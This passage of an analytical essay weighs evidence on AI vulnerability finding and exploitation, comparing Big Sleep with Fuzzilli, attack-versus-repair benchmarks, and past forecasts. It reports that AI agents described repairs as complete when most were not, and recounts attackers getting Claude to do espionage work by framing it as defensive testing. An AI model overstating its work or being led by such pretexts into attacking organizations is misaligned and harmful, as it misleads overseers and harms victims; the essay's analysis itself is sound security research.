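Averaged over the seven systems, repair scored higher than attack in two environments (0.50 to 0.33 and 0.38 to 0.32) and lower in the other three (0 to 0.19, 0 to 0.33 and 0.08 to 0.60). The size of these gaps means little because the criteria for attack and repair differ. It is more informative that none of the systems earned any credit for a repair in two of the environments. But repair did better than attack in a separate set of cryptographic tasks, so the result depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

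Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be due to chance. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is more informative because both used the same supporting software. The newer GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. If this pattern held generally, better models would help attackers more than defenders. But this is a single comparison, and GPT-5.5 had little room left to improve at attack.

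These attacks were also much easier than real ones. The systems received information about the crash at the start, so they didn't have to find the flaw, and they succeeded if they could reproduce its effects. The Firefox experiments by Xiao and colleagues showed that reproducing a flaw's effects is well short of building a working exploit.

The repair task was also easier than real repair, because a patch only had to stop the original attack to count as a success. In the five nonpublic environments, Heldt and colleagues checked whether other exploits still worked once the first had failed. At least one did in 92 of 524 test intervals (18 percent), where an interval is a stretch of testing during which the defender's code did not change. Some intervals involved unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so 18 percent isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

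In a harsher test, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and try to get around it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Heldt and colleagues reviewed the patches closely in only five rounds, so it is unclear how many of the wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

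Agents also judged their own repairs poorly. They described 12 repairs in the nonpublic environments as complete, but nine of these earned less than full marks. This is a warning for tools like CodeMender, because a patch can pass all the automatic checks and still leave attackers another way in. Google's practice of having engineers read each patch during the trial therefore looks sensible, even though it limits how quickly the tool can help.

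### Who gets the best models

Defenders could still have the advantage if they get the best tools first, as the large firms in Project Glasswing did. Google has similar plans for its own agents. SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026 that Google was working to bring Big Sleep and CodeMender into wider use.

Attackers could learn Big Sleep's method without access to the system, because Glazunov and Brand published the design of its predecessor, Naptime. In their tests, GPT-4 Turbo did better with Naptime than Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Any lasting advantage over attackers must therefore come mainly from the underlying model.

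Attackers already get some use out of leading commercial models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's work because it tended to invent results. The framework that GTIG described in November also used several leading models, alongside models the attackers ran themselves.

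Attackers don't need to deceive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the British and US governments' AI testing bodies compared one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. One test involved 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

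The gap was narrower on a simulated company network with weak defenses, where an attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would have had more trouble. The defenders' head start is therefore substantial for difficult exploits in well-protected software, but it helps organizations with weak networks less, because an attacker can sometimes break into them without the best model.

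Not all defenders have this head start. Woodward and Rogoyski count Big Sleep among the concrete successes of AI in cyber defense, but they argue that such benefits go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems. A country that loses access while its enemies keep theirs is in much the same position as a company that patches late.

This happened briefly in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone, including defenders in allied countries. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos two weeks later, and international access to Fable returned on July 1. The interruption was short compared with the months that fixes can take to reach users, but it would not have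 affected attackers running open-weight models on their own machines.

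## What Big Sleep's record says about future AI hacking ability

Big Sleep's public record has three main entries: the SQLite flaw of 2024, a batch of 20 flaws that Google announced in August 2025, and daily use on Chrome's V8 engine since April 2026. Google counted different things each time, so extrapolating a trend from the three is of little use for forecasting, but the 2026 data are informative on their own.

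### Twenty flaws or "dozens"

In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found "multiple" real flaws since its first, but gave no number. In August, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced the agent's "first 20 vulnerabilities" on X, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Most were in open-source software such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick.

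Two months later, Adkins wrote in an essay with colleagues that Google had announced "dozens" of flaws in August, but 20 is less than two dozen. Google may have known of more by October, but the essay refers to the August announcement, so 20 is the figure to use.

iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that Royal Hansen, a Google vice president of engineering, said the flaws came from a "large scale run". He didn't say how large. A Google statement quoted on Slashdot says that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without help, but that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. The experts may have rejected many other reports or none, so we can't tell from these 20 flaws how often the agent was wrong.

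### Big Sleep against a specialized fuzzer

Much better evidence came in October 2026, when Samuel Groß of Google Project Zero compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. Groß is also lead author on the Fuzzilli paper (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023, *FUZZILLI*), so he had little reason to overstate the AI's performance, although his employer sells the AI.

Both tools look for flaws in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually reaches new code within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for any flaw it finds. Both report through ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's issue tracker. Groß counted the reports from April through September 2026:

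| What is counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labeled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's 441 reports include many configuration and integration problems from its early work on V8. In one case, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These problems were real, but they had little effect on security.

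Counting only labeled vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli far ahead, but duplicates then inflate the total. ClusterFuzz recognizes duplicates by a crash signature, which it derives from the chain of functions that was running when the program crashed. One flaw can produce several slightly different signatures. On May 11, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test case had stopped working. No developer had acted on the report, and somebody had most likely fixed the same flaw under another one.

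Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities with at least one code fix that referred to them, and left out reports marked as duplicates or as intended behavior. About 47 percent of Big Sleep's labeled vulnerabilities passed this filter, compared with 21 percent of Fuzzilli's. He calls the result roughly a tie, which seems right, since a gap of eight between counts this small could easily be due to chance. If both tools report the same flaw, though, one report will presumably be marked as a duplicate, and only the other tool's report will count.

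In 2024, Google Project Zero's post on the first SQLite find said that a fuzzer written for the target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep. On V8, a mature and heavily fuzzed program, Big Sleep now does about as well as Fuzzilli, which is that kind of fuzzer. This looks like real progress, but nobody ran the 2024 agent on V8, so it is hard to say how much.

The same post called Big Sleep's early results minor compared with the arrival of the fuzzer AFL, which was quite effective at finding SQLite bugs in 2015. By 2024, after years of fuzzing, AFL seemed to have reached "a natural saturation point". Big Sleep could also run out of bugs it can find in old code, once it has found those that earlier methods missed. On V8 it reviews new code, so it will have new flaws to look for as long as programmers keep making mistakes.

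Groß did not compare the cost per flaw. Engineers had done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient, but not Big Sleep, and had not tuned either system to find flaws cheaply. This is a serious gap for predicting what attackers will do, because Google can afford to run a strong model on every day's changes to V8, but a criminal group with a small budget might do better with a fuzzer.

### What each method misses

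Of the specific bugs the two tools reported, 25 percent overlapped. Groß thinks this measure tends to understate the overlap. One likely reason is that Big Sleep can't find a flaw that developers have already fixed after Fuzzilli reported it. Project Zero therefore also tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could find in principle, and found an overlap of roughly 60 percent.

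The size of the overlap greatly affects the estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and the same arithmetic works here. Suppose Big Sleep and Fuzzilli each find 40 flaws, and 25 percent of all the distinct flaws found were found by both. The tools then share 16 flaws, so Fuzzilli has found 40 percent of Big Sleep's 40. If Fuzzilli finds 40 percent of all flaws, its own 40 finds imply a total of 100. Together the tools have found 64 of these and missed 36. If the overlap is 60 percent instead, they share 30 flaws, the estimated total drops to about 53, and they have missed only about three.

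This assumes that how easily one tool finds a flaw is unrelated to how easily the other does. If some flaws are easy for both, the estimate of what remains is too low. But at either level of overlap, a team that used only one tool would have missed flaws that the other could find. A high count from Big Sleep therefore doesn't mean that the code is free of flaws, and Groß recommends using both tools.

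Different AI models also miss different things. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test by the company Echo, which ran three models on the same versions of three open-source projects. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues. The three models had only one of these in common, and 100 came from a single model. Some of this disagreement would probably appear between two runs of the same model, since a model's output varies. Still, the result weakens the hope that attackers and defenders with similarly strong models will mostly find the same flaws, since an attacker could try a model the defender hadn't used.

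The V8 comparison also provides little evidence about logic flaws, where a program breaks its developers' rules but keeps running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The criminals' zero-day that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in May 2026 was a logic flaw. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says leading models are good at finding such flaws because they can work out what the developer intended, though they still struggle with complicated corporate permission systems. Records based mainly on crashes therefore probably understate what current models can find.

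### Why the counts don't form a trend

Big Sleep's record of one flaw, then 20, then 45 fixed in six months looks like rapid growth. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, an essay by profserious, builds a similar sequence from Big Sleep's two SQLite finds and the 12 zero-days that the startup AISLE found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But AISLE used its own software on a different target, so that sequence shows what the field achieved but can't measure how fast any one system improved.

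In Big Sleep's record, too, nobody outside Google can separate the effect of better models from that of more computing time, different targets or less human help. In 2024 the agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people selected the target and code changes. In 2025, GTIG's clues narrowed the search for CVE-2025-6965. By 2026 the agent was running automatically every day, presumably on a much newer model, and searching code that Google maintains.

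Big Sleep's record also leaves out most of its failures. The V8 data are better because they show how many reports led nowhere, but they don't show how often Big Sleep reviewed a flawed change and missed the flaw. A forecaster would need that number to estimate its success rate.

Big Sleep is also only one part of Google's AI flaw-finding. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports that two Chrome versions released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, while the previous 23 versions together fixed 1,036. The average rose from about 45 per version to 536. Google uses Gemini across Chrome to find, sort and patch flaws, and anyone tracking only Big Sleep's results on V8 would have missed most of this. Some of the increase must come from clearing old flaws, and people and fuzzers found some of the bugs, so it is not a twelvefold gain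 in AI ability.

### From finding flaws to carrying out attacks

None of these counts involves an attack, so the step from "AI finds flaws" to "AI conducts attacks" needs its own evidence.

In July 2025, Joyce wrote that Google had seen attackers use AI for code, deepfakes and phishing emails, but nothing like "an agentic attacker or an agentic attack". She added that she fully expected such attacks, and she was soon proved right. That same month, as Adkins and colleagues recount, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands during the attack. In August, Anthropic reported the criminal who had used Claude to automate almost a whole extortion campaign, which may already have been under way when Joyce wrote.

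Larger operations followed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to compromise that many credentials in that time. In November 2026, GTIG reported the framework that exploited already patched flaws with no human input. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) also covers it. Joyce's forecast gave no date or probability, though, so almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

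Google announced Big Sleep's first find in November 2024. Eighteen months later, in May 2026, GTIG reported the first criminal zero-day that it believes AI helped develop. A single pair of dates can't establish how far attackers generally lag behind defenders, and this pair is weak evidence.

The second date is when Google noticed. GTIG inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit's code. An attacker who tidied the code, or used the model only to find the flaw, would have left no such signs, so criminals may have done the same thing months earlier. The first date is also uncertain, because Project Zero claimed only the first public example.

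The two events also differ in that Big Sleep had only found a flaw, while the criminals had a working exploit, though it was useful only to someone who already had a valid username and password. The lag also varies widely with the later event chosen. From the same Big Sleep announcement, it is about nine months to Anthropic's extortion case and 24 months to GTIG's report on the automated framework.

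Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers using AI to prepare. The hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Others experimented with a plug-in for Claude containing material from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. Google can observe some of this work when attackers use Google's models, but it would see much less if a group ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

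### How forecasts have turned out

Few published forecasts of AI hacking ability cite Big Sleep, and those that do are vague. In the headline of its article on Big Sleep's first find, ITPro told readers not to hold their breath for "game-changing AI bug hunting tools any time soon". About 17 months later, Project Glasswing brought the surge in disclosures that Mosk measured, so the headline was wrong unless "soon" meant less than a year and a half.

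Adkins and colleagues, who cited Big Sleep in October 2025, predicted AI's hacking ability more accurately than its consequences. They expected attackers might research flaws during an operation instead of months in advance. The automated framework of November 2026 came close to this, although it worked only on flaws with published patches. The figures so far don't show their "singularity event for cyber attackers". The claim that defenders no longer have time to patch was true for PaperCut's customers, but VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation was still more than two months.

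Outside the Big Sleep debate, John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, told Axios in August 2025 (*Cybersecurity's dual AI reality*) that attackers were moving away from using one known flaw against dozens of organizations. He expected more attacks designed for a single victim, and said the threat landscape could change radically by the next year. GTIG's 2026 data point the other way, since exploitation of known flaws (N-days) grew much faster than exploitation of zero-days.

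Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University predicted that AI would drive more zero-day attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. He reasoned that such attacks were rare because few people had the skill to find new flaws and build exploits for them. Zero-days did rise in 2026, but most of the increase came in August, and nobody has shown that AI caused it.

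He made the prediction when AI systems were finding only about 2 percent of the flaws in the study he was discussing. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) explains why such a low score should not be dismissed. On many benchmarks, he argues, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. By that logic, a system at 2 percent is five doublings from 64 percent, and steady progress can look negligible until quite late.

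Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, mostly about mathematics, programming and revenue. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd himself expected AI to reach 23 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

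Forecasters should correct for this only up to a point, because the boldest forecast overestimated the pace of progress even though most others underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

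Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Hacking looks similar so far. AI's ability to find flaws has grown much faster than most people expected, while the number of flaws attackers are known to exploit each month rose by about 70 percent between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. A forecaster could reasonably expect the next model to find more flaws than the experts predict and still be cautious about how soon attackers will use that ability.
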